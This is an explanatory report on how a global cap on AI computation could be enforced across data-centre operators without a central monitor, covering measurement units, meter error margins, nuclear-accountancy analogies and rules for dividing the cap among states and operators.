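# Enforcing a global compute cap across many data-centre operators without central monitoring

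## What a compute cap limits, and how it can hold without a central monitor

A global compute cap limits the total computation ("compute") that all AI data centres together may perform in a stated period, such as three months. Companies make AI models more capable largely by using more computation, which runs on specialised chips in large buildings that draw a great deal of electricity. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is therefore easier to govern than data or algorithms, which people can copy freely. Outsiders can detect large data centres, only a few firms make the chips, sellers can refuse to supply them, and owners can measure what the chips do. No global compute cap exists as of December 2026, so how to enforce one is still a design question.

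### Chips, data centres and who controls them

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. Engineers measure its speed in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and that one chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts. Since some chips are many times faster than others, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would do the same work. An H100-equivalent hour is the amount of computation one H100 does in an hour.

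Data centres use these chips for two main kinds of work. Training makes a model, using tens of thousands of chips that process data together. Inference runs the finished model to answer its users. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in The New York Times in August 2026 that training works best when the chips have extremely fast connections to one another, while a wider network of sites can share the work of inference. A cap on total computation counts both. OpenAI, one of the largest users, split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and the combined work of research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A rule that covered only training would therefore miss roughly half of that company's computation.

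The company that runs a data centre (the operator) is often not the company whose models run there (the developer). OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A site-level cap has to bind the operator, because the operator controls the chips and the power supply. A developer that rents from three operators draws on all three operators' shares of the cap. States can sign a treaty and compel the operators on their territory to comply, and some may run data centres of their own. Ownership is fairly concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

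Suppose four operators own all the AI chips in the world and agree on a cap of 2 billion H100-equivalent hours per 90-day quarter, which has 2,160 hours.

| Operator | H100-equivalents owned | Hours at full use (millions) | Allocation (millions of hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500,000 | 1,080 | 800 |
| B | 375,000 | 810 | 600 |
| C | 250,000 | 540 | 400 |
| D | 125,000 | 270 | 200 |
| Total | 1,250,000 | 2,700 | 2,000 |

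An allocation is the share of the cap that one operator may use in the period. In this example, each allocation is about 74% of what the operator's chips could do, so an operator that ran all its chips at full capacity would use up its allocation on the 67th day and have to stop for the remaining 23. The example is small compared with real operations. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Anthropic alone was using 1.19 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, nearly as much as all four operators own.

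### Four limits that people confuse

Discussions of "limiting compute" run together at least four different rules, and only two of them put a ceiling on the world total.

A limit on chips owned bounds total computation if it covers every owner, because a chip can perform only so many operations in an hour. It needs no meters, because the bound holds whether the chips are busy or idle. But to guarantee 2,000 million hours by ownership alone, the four operators would have to shrink their combined stock from 1.25 million H100-equivalents to about 926,000, and they could not exceed that number in a busy week by running fewer chips in a quiet one. The limit would also have to count computing capacity rather than chips. Epoch AI finds that the raw performance of a single AI chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, so a fixed number of chips would permit more computation with every generation.

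Here, "compute cap" means a limit on computation per period. It limits total computation directly and lets operators keep spare chips, but someone or something has to measure use.

The most familiar compute limits apply to the size of a single training run, and several governments already attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. These limits don't cap total computation. If no run could exceed 10 million H100-equivalent hours, operator A could still fit 108 runs of that size into a quarter, or use all its hours for inference. Sastry and colleagues use "compute caps" in a different sense, for physical limits on the networking between chips. Those limits make it hard to join many chips into one large run, but they don't limit the total computation the chips do separately.

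Another kind of rule limits the share of compute that goes to one purpose. For instance, a developer might be allowed to use no more than half of its compute to make its models more capable. Under such a rule, the amount of compute allowed for that purpose grows with the developer's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2025, and a company growing at that rate could comply with a 50% rule while doing four times as much capabilities research as the year before. The rule also requires someone to establish what each piece of work was for, which is far more intrusive than establishing how much work there was.

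Who the limit covers matters as much as what it counts. Capping only the handful of companies at the frontier would slow them down, but it would not limit the world's total compute. Most AI compute probably does not go to those companies, as Epoch AI pointed out in May 2026.

### Why the total can hold when nobody observes it

The obvious way to enforce a cap on computation per period is to have one body watch every site, keep a running sum, and order a stop when the sum reaches the limit. The alternative is to divide the cap beforehand. Write $C$ for the cap, $a_i$ for the allocation of operator $i$, and $u_i$ for what that operator really uses. If $u_i \le a_i$ at every site, and the allocations add up to no more than the cap, then

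$$\sum_i u_i \;\le\; \sum_i a_i \;\le\; C.$$

Nobody has to know the world's total use. Operator B needs to know its own use and its allocation of 600 million hours, and anyone who can read the list of allocations can check that they add up to 2,000 million. If B uses only 550 million, the world total is lower.

The mathematics is trivial, so all the difficulty is in the premises. There are four besides the agreement on shares, and the example gives a rough idea of what happens when each one fails.

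- The list has to cover every site. A fifth operator that nobody knows about, with 50,000 H100-equivalents at full use, adds 108 million hours. This is the premise with the worst record so far: Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in spite of American export controls.
- Every meter has to be sound. If all the meters miss 3% of the work, four operators who each record exactly their allocation will have performed about 2,062 million hours.
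- Something has to stop the work when the allocation runs out. If A's chips all keep going for one extra day, A overshoots by 12 million hours.
- Nobody may spend the same allowance twice. Suppose D lends 50 million unused hours to C and then uses them at its own site as well. C's books look fine, D's books look fine if D leaves out the loan, and the total can reach 2,050 million.

These failures are at least bounded. The world total can exceed the cap by no more than the sum of the individual excesses, plus whatever the unlisted sites do, and hours that other operators leave unused offset part of it. A cheat who overspends by 12 million hours does 12 million hours of damage to the total; the arithmetic does not come apart for the other three. (Their willingness to go on complying is another matter.)

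A central monitor would solve only some of these problems. It would easily prevent double spending, because a single ledger with one keeper would show that D's 50 million hours had gone to C. It would also notice sooner that total use was on course to exceed the cap. But it could not watch a site it did not know about, and it would depend on the same meters and the same means of stopping a chip. Doing without a central monitor therefore mainly makes bookkeeping harder and detection slower. It has much less effect on whether every site is covered and the meters are sound, the two assumptions that would worry an inspector most under either arrangement.

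### Degrees of decentralisation

"Without central monitoring" describes arrangements in which no single body sees the use of every site as it happens. They can still include common rules, local meters and mutual inspection.

At the more centralised end, a single issuer grants licences, which are cryptographically signed messages that each let a chip do a stated amount of work before it needs another. The issuer knows how many hours it has granted to each operator but does not see the workloads. It still has a great deal of power because it can refuse to sign. In an intermediate arrangement, each state would license the sites on its own territory while the other states inspect its records, or a licence would need signatures from several rival parties to be valid. At the least centralised end, there is no common authority. Operators meter themselves, exchange signed records and check one another's.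 Nobody can switch off another operator's chips, so the others cannot directly stop a cheat and can respond only through measures outside the system.

One reason to accept these complications is secrecy. From a live record of chip use, a competitor or a rival army could tell when a developer had begun a large training run and roughly how large it was. Sastry and colleagues list the leakage of strategic and commercial information among the main risks of governing compute. Another reason is distrust. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, assume that the United States and China will not take each other's word, and their draft treaty specifically provides for each to verify compliance by its own efforts. A state that distrusts its rival is also unlikely to trust a monitoring agency in which that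 rival has a vote.

The remaining reason is fear that a body able to halt any data centre in the world would have power over every business and ministry that had come to depend on AI. Sastry and colleagues count the concentration of power as a separate risk. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would open some pathways to authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course would. Dividing the cap only partly addresses this fear. A single licence issuer that sees no workloads largely solves the secrecy problem, but it could still halt any data centre.

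### The position in December 2026

Several proposals to slow AI are in circulation, and most of them would limit something other than total compute.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) produced in November 2025, has the mechanisms closest to those of a global compute cap. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above a set size, require approval for smaller ones down to a second threshold, and restrict some research. To support these limits, it would also locate the world's AI chips and monitor their use. The treaty would not cap total compute, and people could keep using existing AI systems. The design is fairly centralised, with an executive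 council at the top. Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not yet exist.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026 as a recommendation, has the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Readers who discussed it with its authors say the plan slows algorithmic progress while the stock of compute keeps growing, which is nearly the opposite of a compute cap. One of these readers preferred a variant that heavily restricts the supply of compute, and guessed that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. That variant would cap total compute by limiting the number of chips owned. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, defines pacing in terms of when AIs above a given capability level appear.

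Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has drawn the most attention. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination, and said that pacing would not mean halting training. He also suggested an international "speed limit" on AI that improves itself and compared it to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned to American legislation and again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he weighed a legal limit on the computing power that companies devote to expanding capabilities against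 a ban on training or deploying models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He preferred the ban. He gave no values for the thresholds and would leave them to a government agency, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. OpenAI's leaders answered within hours by proposing a movable ceiling on how far a superintelligence may surpass humans, which is also a limit on capability.

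A global cap would need the consent of the United States and China, and neither government has shown much interest. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying America must stay ahead of China, while President Xi used a summit in New Delhi to promote a China-led open-source AI network. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). They have not ruled out all cooperation, since Amodei's November essay mentions American steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. A slowdown also might not need China's consent. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, argues that the United States could restrict its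 own companies' compute and probably keep its lead. That may be right, but a national limit would not cap the world total.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". Its announced subjects are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. They do not include a limit on compute, though any such limit would need independent checks.

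## Choosing what to count and allowing for imprecise meters

Operator B cannot stop at 600 million hours unless it knows what counts as an hour and how many it has used. Its rivals also need a figure they can check. B can measure the arithmetic its chips do far better than outsiders can. Outsiders can read B's electricity meter, but they can infer little about the arithmetic from it. Five units are realistic candidates for the cap.

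| Unit | What it misses | Who can read it | How a reading can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Nothing, in principle | The operator; outsiders only with its help | The result depends on assumptions about efficiency and number format |
| Chip-hours | How fast each chip is | The operator, and a customer who pays by the hour | An operator with newer chips does more work per recorded hour |
| H100-equivalent hours | How efficiently the software uses the chip | As for chip-hours, with an agreed conversion table | The table can underrate some chips |
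| Electricity | How many operations each joule paid for | A grid company, or an inspector with a meter | Cooling and number formats change the ratio |
| Installed capacity × time | Idle time | Outsiders, roughly, from satellite images and sales figures | It overstates use, and chip counts are uncertain |

FLOP is the most direct unit but the hardest to verify, and developers usually estimate it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which help companies work out whether a model crosses a threshold in the EU's AI Act, describe two methods. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of a chip and the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak the chips achieve. The architecture method, for a large language model, multiplies the number of parameters (adjustable numbers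 in the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, and then by roughly six operations. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on H100 chips come to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, at an assumed utilisation of 50%. An outsider could not tell if the real utilisation was 35%, which would make the true figure 30% lower.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies use the same hardware formula when reporting on their customers, with a default utilisation where nobody has measured the actual figure. An operator whose software achieved higher utilisation than the default would do more computation than it reported.

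Cloud companies already record chip-hours, along with the type of chip, to bill their customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as usable today, while tamper-resistant counters on the chip still need years of development. However, each company's records cover only its own operations. When a company rents out chips, the customer can contradict its figures, but a company that trains models on its own chips has no customer who could do this.

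Electricity is the quantity an outsider can measure most accurately. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes an external meter, connected to the power supplies of a server with four Nvidia H100s, that is accurate to about 0.1%. Sensors inside the chips are much worse. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) reports that those in the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, measure power during only 25% of the running time.

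Even with a perfect electricity meter, someone must still convert joules into operations. For *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ran matrix multiplications on one A100 under 60 combinations of settings. The energy per operation varied about 25-fold, mostly with the number format. Because the operator chooses the format, the researchers conclude that power readings alone constrain hidden computation only weakly. A reading at the edge of the site is even less precise because it includes cooling and other equipment, which Epoch AI estimates add 20–50% to the power drawn by the computing hardware. If a site draws 120 megawatts, its computing hardware may be using anywhere from 80 to 100.

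Governments already use installed capacity in law. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an American rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute. Capacity multiplied by time also gives a useful upper limit on use, though outsiders know it only approximately, since most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. But it is too blunt to measure use itself, because the four operators' capacity comes to 2,700 million hours a quarter whether they use 2,000 million of them or all.

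H100-equivalent hours look like the best compromise, because operators already keep most of the records and nobody has to know the utilisation. In the four-operator example, a chip as fast as an H100 uses one hour of allocation for each hour in which it does any work, however efficiently it runs. The weakness is that better software gets more FLOP out of the same allocation. If average utilisation rose from 40% to 50%, the four operators would do 25% more arithmetic without breaking the cap. Electricity and capacity are still useful cross-checks, since an operator that reports few hours but draws a lot of power would need to explain the discrepancy.

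### Converting between chips and number formats

Most AI chips can work with numbers of different lengths, and they run faster on shorter, less precise ones. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit ones, compared with 19.5 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Anyone who counts operations therefore has to decide whether an 8-bit operation should count as much as a 32-bit one.

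The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their number format. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter. It counts either the raw number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If "equivalent" means weighting each operation by its bit length, then 10²³ 8-bit operations still count as 10²³, although they are equivalent to only half that many 16-bit operations, while 10²³ 32-bit operations count as 2 × 10²³. A developer therefore gains nothing by relabelling its work in another format.

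Counting chip-hours avoids having to choose a number length for counting operations on any single chip, but it lets operators do up to twice as many operations by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Converting other chips into H100 equivalents still requires that choice. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, which makes one of Google's TPUv7 chips equivalent to about 2.3 H100s. Scher and colleagues use the H100's 16-bit speed of 990 trillion operations a second, or a score that multiplies speed by number length. The methods mostly agree, because halving the number length usually doubles the speed.

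The difference between a chip's specification and its real performance causes more trouble. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* that slow connections between chips, overheating and faults all reduce what a chip delivers. They work for a Shanghai company and propose their own metering unit. They rated the same chips both from data sheets and by empirical calibration, and the two ratings differed by 74% for AMD's MI300X and by 31% in the opposite direction for Huawei's Ascend 910B.

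Suppose operator D owned only Ascends and the treaty used the lower rating. D's 200 million recorded hours would be 290 million at the higher rating. The 90 million hour difference would come from one line in the conversion table, even if every meter were accurate.

Under a cap, owners want low ratings for their chips because a low rating makes their allocation last longer. Sellers in a compute market want high ratings, and Li and colleagues designed their checks to catch exaggeration, so a cap could use only part of their method. The safest basis for the table is probably each chip's published peak speed. Chips usually run below their peak, so the recorded computation would usually exceed the true amount, but this rule would disadvantage owners of the chips that fall furthest short.

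The choice of reference chip hardly matters. Li and colleagues prove that replacing it leaves all relative measurements the same, like switching from feet to metres, so the unit can remain in use after the H100 is retired. Companies already use or plan to use similar units. The exchange operator CME Group and the data firm Silicon Data have announced compute futures whose conversion unit is one H100 running 16-bit arithmetic for an hour. The Chinese company DataCanvas bills customers in "degrees of compute", each equal to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second for an hour. At the peak speeds given above, an H100 hour is about 3.2 degrees.

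### Why a limit on run size leaves the total open

A limit on the size of each training run does not limit total computation. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP, but anyone could do any number of smaller runs without oversight.

If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, about 40% of its 16-bit peak, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours and a run of 10²² FLOP about 6,900. In one quarter, the four operators could use their full capacity for about 3,900 of the larger runs, if inspectors approved them all, or about 389,000 of the smaller ones, which need no approval. Either way, they would use 2,700 million chip-hours, 35% more than the cap, without any single run exceeding the limit. Scher and colleagues, assuming 8-bit arithmetic, calculate that 16 H100s,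 the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored, could reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, so such a cluster could complete twelve of these runs a quarter.

The treaty is meant to prevent powerful new models, so this is hardly a flaw in it. Its definition of a training run also covers large searches that train many versions of a model with different settings, which closes off one way of splitting a big run into small ones. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) proposes ways for cloud companies to detect such splitting. These methods would help against a big run disguised as small ones but would do nothing about a thousand small runs that really are separate.

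Training thresholds also leave out inference, and this omission now matters more. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* discusses reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer. On some benchmarks, an ordinary model of similar scale would have needed ten times as much training compute to match them.

### Logging everything the chips do

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the kind of record a cap on total compute would need, although they designed it for a rule about the share of compute that goes to each purpose. They want AI companies to move compute away from making models more capable and to prove that they have done so. Each company would keep a database that lists, for every workload, the GPU-hours used (hours of one AI chip's time), the chip type, the user, the time, and the code, data or model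 involved. The company would convert the GPU-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, sort the workloads by purpose and estimate how much compute stood idle. It would then publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion ratios and an estimated error rate, and an outside auditor would verify it.

A cap could use the same log without sorting by purpose, which is the step most open to argument. The fortnightly figures would also give early warning. If A ran at full capacity, its disclosure on day 56 would show that it had used 672 million of its 800 million hours. The other operators would then have ten days, minus the time the auditor took, to ask what A planned to do when its remaining hours ran out.

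Idle time needs an explicit rule. Dean and Larsen include spare chips, downtime and new racks that have not started work, and in their example these make up 7% of a company's compute. Under a cap the proportion is much larger, because an operator complies by leaving chips idle. Operator A has to account for 280 million idle hours out of 1,080 million. Idle chips compute nothing, so their hours should not count toward the cap. But if operators could just declare their chips idle, a false declaration would be the easiest way to cheat. A cautious rule would count every hour of every chip unless the operator could prove that the chip did no work. This is fairly simple to prove for a rack without power, but harder for a "hot spare", a chip that stays switched on so that it can replace a failed one immediately.

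A cap on total computation should count repeated, failed and discarded work, since an operator could otherwise label ordinary work as a repeat. During training, chips often throw away intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. The European Commission lets developers leave this recomputation and failed experiments out of their estimates, but makes them include the computation behind synthetic training data that they generated privately and then discarded. Those rules make sense for judging how capable a model might be. For a cap, the better measure is the one Kimpson and colleagues use, which counts the operations the hardware executes rather than those the algorithm requires. On that basis, work repeated after a crash counts twice. Inspectors who rerun a job to check it also use computing time, and the parties would have to agree beforehand whose allocation it comes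 from.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic logging method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would put companies under great pressure to cheat, but that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. They reached this figure by argument, and nobody has measured it in practice. It also applies to a harder task than enforcing a cap. They single out two attacks as possible even without explicit deception. One is passing off capabilities research as something else, which would not matter under a cap because it would not change a company's total. The other is using external compute, which would matter just as much under a cap if the outside operator failed to record the hours.

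Regulators have so far accepted much larger errors. The European Commission asks only that a developer's estimate of training compute be accurate to within 30%. This does little harm when the estimate is compared with a threshold, because the error matters only for models close to it, but under a cap the whole error goes into the total.

### Random errors, systematic errors and the safety margin

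Meter errors partly cancel if they go in different directions at different sites, but add up if they all go the same way. Suppose first that true use is 5% above the reading everywhere, perhaps because all four operators rely on the same faulty conversion table. If each operator records exactly its allocation, the records total 2,000 million hours but the chips have run for 2,100 million, leaving 100 million unrecorded. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the unrecorded hours provide about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for 144 training runs at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

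Now suppose that each operator's reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5%. In millions of hours, that is 40 for A, 30 for B, 20 for C and 10 for D. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\sqrt{40^2 + 30^2 + 20^2 + 10^2} \approx 55$$

The typical error in the total is therefore 55 million hours, with an overcount as likely as an undercount. With a hundred operators of equal size, it would be 10 million. Errors cancel much more fully within a large site. If each of A's 500,000 chips had an independent 5% error, the error in A's total would be less than 0.01%. Any sizeable error in a large operator's count is therefore almost certainly systematic: a wrong conversion ratio, a meter with a constant bias, or a class of work that nobody logs.

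Operators' incentives also make low readings more likely to persist. An operator will immediately repair a meter that reads too high, but may leave one that reads too low unrepaired. It seems prudent to assume that most uncorrected errors favour the operators, and to base the margin on the worst case.

The margin follows from a small change to the inequality behind the cap. Let $m_i$ be operator $i$'s reading, and suppose that true use can exceed it by at most a fraction $e_i$, so that $u_i \le (1+e_i)\,m_i$. Each operator stops when its reading reaches its allocation $a_i$. The total then stays within the cap $C$ if

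$$\sum_i (1+e_i)\,a_i \;\le\; C.$$

If the error fraction $e$ is the same for every operator, the allocations must total no more than $C/(1+e)$. When $e$ is 5%, that limit is 2,000 / 1.05, or about 1,905 million hours. A's allocation falls from 800 million to 762 million hours, B's to 571 million, C's to 381 million and D's to 190 million. Less accurate meters would reduce the allocations further.

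| True use above the reading | Hidden hours if readings total 2,000 million (millions) | Equivalent runs of 10²⁴ FLOP | Highest safe sum of allocations (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 29 | 1,980 |
| 5% | 100 | 144 | 1,905 |
| 6% (Dean and Larsen's estimate) | 120 | 173 | 1,887 |
| 30% (European Commission's margin) | 600 | 864 | 1,538 |

If the parties were confident that the errors were random, they could accept a small chance of exceeding the cap and use a smaller margin. With four operators, the margin would shrink only slightly. To keep the total under 2,000 million with 95% confidence, the allocations could sum to 1,914 million. With a hundred equal operators, they could sum to 1,984 million.

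A uniform margin gives operators no reason to buy better meters. If each operator's margin depended on its own proven error, A could raise its allocation from 762 to 792 million hours by cutting its error from 5% to 1%. The extra 30 million hours would cover the cost of a good deal of metering. The operator should have to prove the improvement to its rivals, because otherwise it could gain hours by overstating its accuracy.

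### Nuclear material accountancy

Nuclear inspectors have the longest experience with this kind of problem. A state with civil nuclear plants has to show that nobody has diverted plutonium or enriched uranium, and no scale or chemical test is exact. Under the rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a plant's operator draws up a material balance for each period between two stocktakings:

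$$\text{MUF} = (PB + X - Y) - PE$$

The "material unaccounted for", or MUF, is $PB + X - Y - PE$, where $PB$ is the stock at the beginning, $X$ is what came in, $Y$ is what went out and $PE$ is the stock the operator measures at the end. If the plant handles separate items, such as sealed fuel rods, the MUF should be zero, and any other value calls for an investigation. If it handles powders and liquids in bulk, the IAEA expects some difference because of measurement error and the nature of the processing. Combining the uncertainties of all the measurements gives a standard deviation for the MUF, which inspectors can use to judge whether a given MUF is larger than chance would explain.

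Chips can be counted one by one, so an inspector who finds 499,990 of A's 500,000 should ask about the other ten. Hours of use have to be measured, more like a powder. To find the hours unaccounted for, an inspector can multiply capacity by time, then subtract recorded use and proven idle time. Plutonium is still in the building at the end of the period and can be weighed again, but computation leaves nothing to weigh, so this balance is only as good as the evidence that the idle chips were idle.

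However the inspectors draw up the balance, they have to choose how large a discrepancy will trigger an alarm. Suppose the hours unaccounted for across all four operators have a standard deviation of 55 million when everyone is honest. An alarm set at 90 million will go off by chance in about 5% of quarters. But an operator that hides 55 million hours will escape detection about three times in four, and the inspectors will have a 95% chance of noticing only if it hides 180 million. Setting the alarm at 55 million would catch an operator hiding that amount half the time, but would raise the false alarm rate to 16%, or roughly one every year and a half. Because some alarms will be false, the inspectors have to investigate each one before they penalise anyone.

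Keeping a running total helps detect slow cheating, and the IAEA defines a cumulative MUF that adds up the results of several periods. If the operator hides 55 million hours every quarter, the cumulative figure after a year is 220 million, while random errors have grown only to 110 million. With the same 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of detection rises from about 26% to 64%. But a meter with a constant bias produces the same pattern, so the inspectors would still have to work out whether the operator was cheating or the meter was inaccurate.

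More frequent balances help against sudden cheating. With monthly balances, the standard deviation falls to about 18 million hours, and inspectors would have a 95% chance of noticing 60 million hidden hours in a single month. But they would also run twelve tests a year instead of four, which would raise the chance of at least one false alarm a year from 19% to 46%.

Nuclear material accountancy works worst at plants with high throughput, because the error grows with throughput while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. The IAEA expects an uncertainty in the material balance of 0.2% for uranium enrichment and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. It treats about 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb. At a reprocessing plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium between stocktakings, one standard deviation is 8 kg. With equally good scales, a plant that handles 8,000 kg has a standard deviation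 of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs.

A compute cap has the same weakness, but more severely. If the four operators matched the 0.2% measurement error of an enrichment plant, the standard deviation of their total would be 4 million hours, or nearly six runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. To have a 95% chance of detecting one such run, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, inspectors would have to reduce the standard deviation to about 0.2 million hours, or 0.01% of the total. The external electricity meter on that H100 server has about ten times this error, even before anyone converts energy into operations. Scher and colleagues also cite a trend by which the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year, so the amount that matters is shrinking.

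At large nuclear plants, inspectors supplement the material accounts with surveillance and seals, which can reveal a diversion too small to show up in the accounts. Accounts of chip-hours can keep the world total to within a few per cent of the cap, but a treaty meant to stop one dangerous training run would also need a limit on the size of each run, with its own checks.

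## Dividing the cap among operators

The allocations can be of any size and go to anyone, as long as they add up to no more than the cap. Negotiators therefore need some other basis for deciding who gets how much, which is what they are most likely to fight over.

### States, operators or developers

Developers that rent their chips cannot switch them off, so the choice is between operators, which control the chips, and states, which sign the treaty. The practical answer is probably to divide the cap twice. The treaty gives each state a share, and each state divides its share among the operators whose sites it hosts. If $S_s$ is the share of state $s$, the cap $C$ holds when

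$$\sum_s S_s \le C \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i \in s} a_i \le S_s \ \text{ for every state } s.$$

Suppose state X hosts operators A and B, and state Y hosts C and D. Under the starting allocations, X's share is 1,400 million hours and Y's is 600 million. The states only have to agree on these two shares. X could then auction its hours, and Y could give all of its hours to C, without the other's consent.

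The extra level adds a new way for the cap to fail. If Y allocates 650 million hours, C and D can both stay within their allocations while the world total exceeds the cap by 50 million. Every other state must therefore be able to read Y's list of allocations.

An operator with sites in both states needs two allocations. If A kept 100,000 of its chips in Y, those chips could use up to 216 million of Y's 600 million hours. Y might well require a foreign operator to bring hours from its home state's share.

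### Renting from several operators

A developer that owns no chips might rent 100 million hours from A, 60 million from B and 40 million from C in one quarter. The three operators record those 200 million hours because the work ran on their chips, and the developer records the same hours because it paid for them. If the operators' records come to 2,000 million hours and an inspector adds the developer's report, the inspector counts 200 million hours twice, gets a total of 2,200 million and wrongly finds a breach of the cap.

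The opposite error, in which nobody counts the rented hours, is worse. Suppose the treaty gives the developer its own allocation, and the operators and the developer each leave the rented hours out of their accounts because they assume the other side is counting them. If the operators also use their full allocations on other work, the chips run for 2,200 million hours and every account still balances.

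Both errors disappear if each hour counts once, against the allocation of the operator whose site ran the chip. Inspectors can then compare the developer's records with the operators' records, but should never add them. A treaty could still let developers hold hours, as long as they had to transfer those hours to an operator before their jobs could run.

### Six ways to share out the hours

The table uses some figures not yet given in the example. Before the cap, A, B, C and D used 1,050, 800, 400 and 250 million hours a quarter, a total of 2,500 million. They completed 1,000, 700, 550 and 250 million standard tasks, so C completed the most tasks per hour. State X has 400 million people and state Y has 1,200 million. In an auction, A would pay up to $1.50 for an hour, B $1.00, C $0.60 and D $0.40.

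| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | $\gamma H_i$ | 840 | 640 | 320 | 200 |
| Installed capacity | $C \times K_i / K$ | 800 | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| Efficiency benchmark | $O_i \times \beta \times f_i$ | 800 | 560 | 440 | 200 |
| Equal shares | $C / n$ | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Population | $C \times P_s / P$, then by capacity within each state | 286 | 214 | 1,000 | 500 |
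| Auction | Highest bids first | 1,080 | 810 | 110 | 0 |

*Allocations are in millions of hours. $H_i$ is an operator's past use, $K_i$ its capacity, $O_i$ its output, $n$ the number of operators and $P_s$ a state's population. $K$ and $P$ without a subscript are totals.*

**Past use.** This rule divides the cap in proportion to each operator's past use, which emissions schemes call grandfathering. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) sets a company's allocation at its past emissions multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ below one, which here is 2,000 / 2,500, or 0.8. The rule suits A and B, whose chips were already busy, and penalises C, which left a quarter of its capacity idle. If the operators know in advance which period will count, they have a reason to inflate their use during it. By running its idle chips on useless work, C could raise its recorded use from 400 to 540 million hours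 and its allocation from 320 to 409 million, which would shrink the others' allocations. The usual defence is to choose a period that ended before anyone expected a cap, but then the parties depend on records that nobody kept with a treaty in mind.

**Installed capacity.** This rule gives the allocations used in the rest of the example. It gives operators a reason to add chips before the reference date. If D alone doubled its chips, its allocation would rise from 200 to 364 million hours. If all four operators doubled theirs, no allocation would change, but the agreement would become more fragile because A could exceed its allocation by 1,360 million hours in a quarter, instead of 280 million, by running every chip. However, an operator with a hidden warehouse of existing chips would gain hours by declaring it. This might help considerably, since the system's weakest assumption is that the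 list covers every site.

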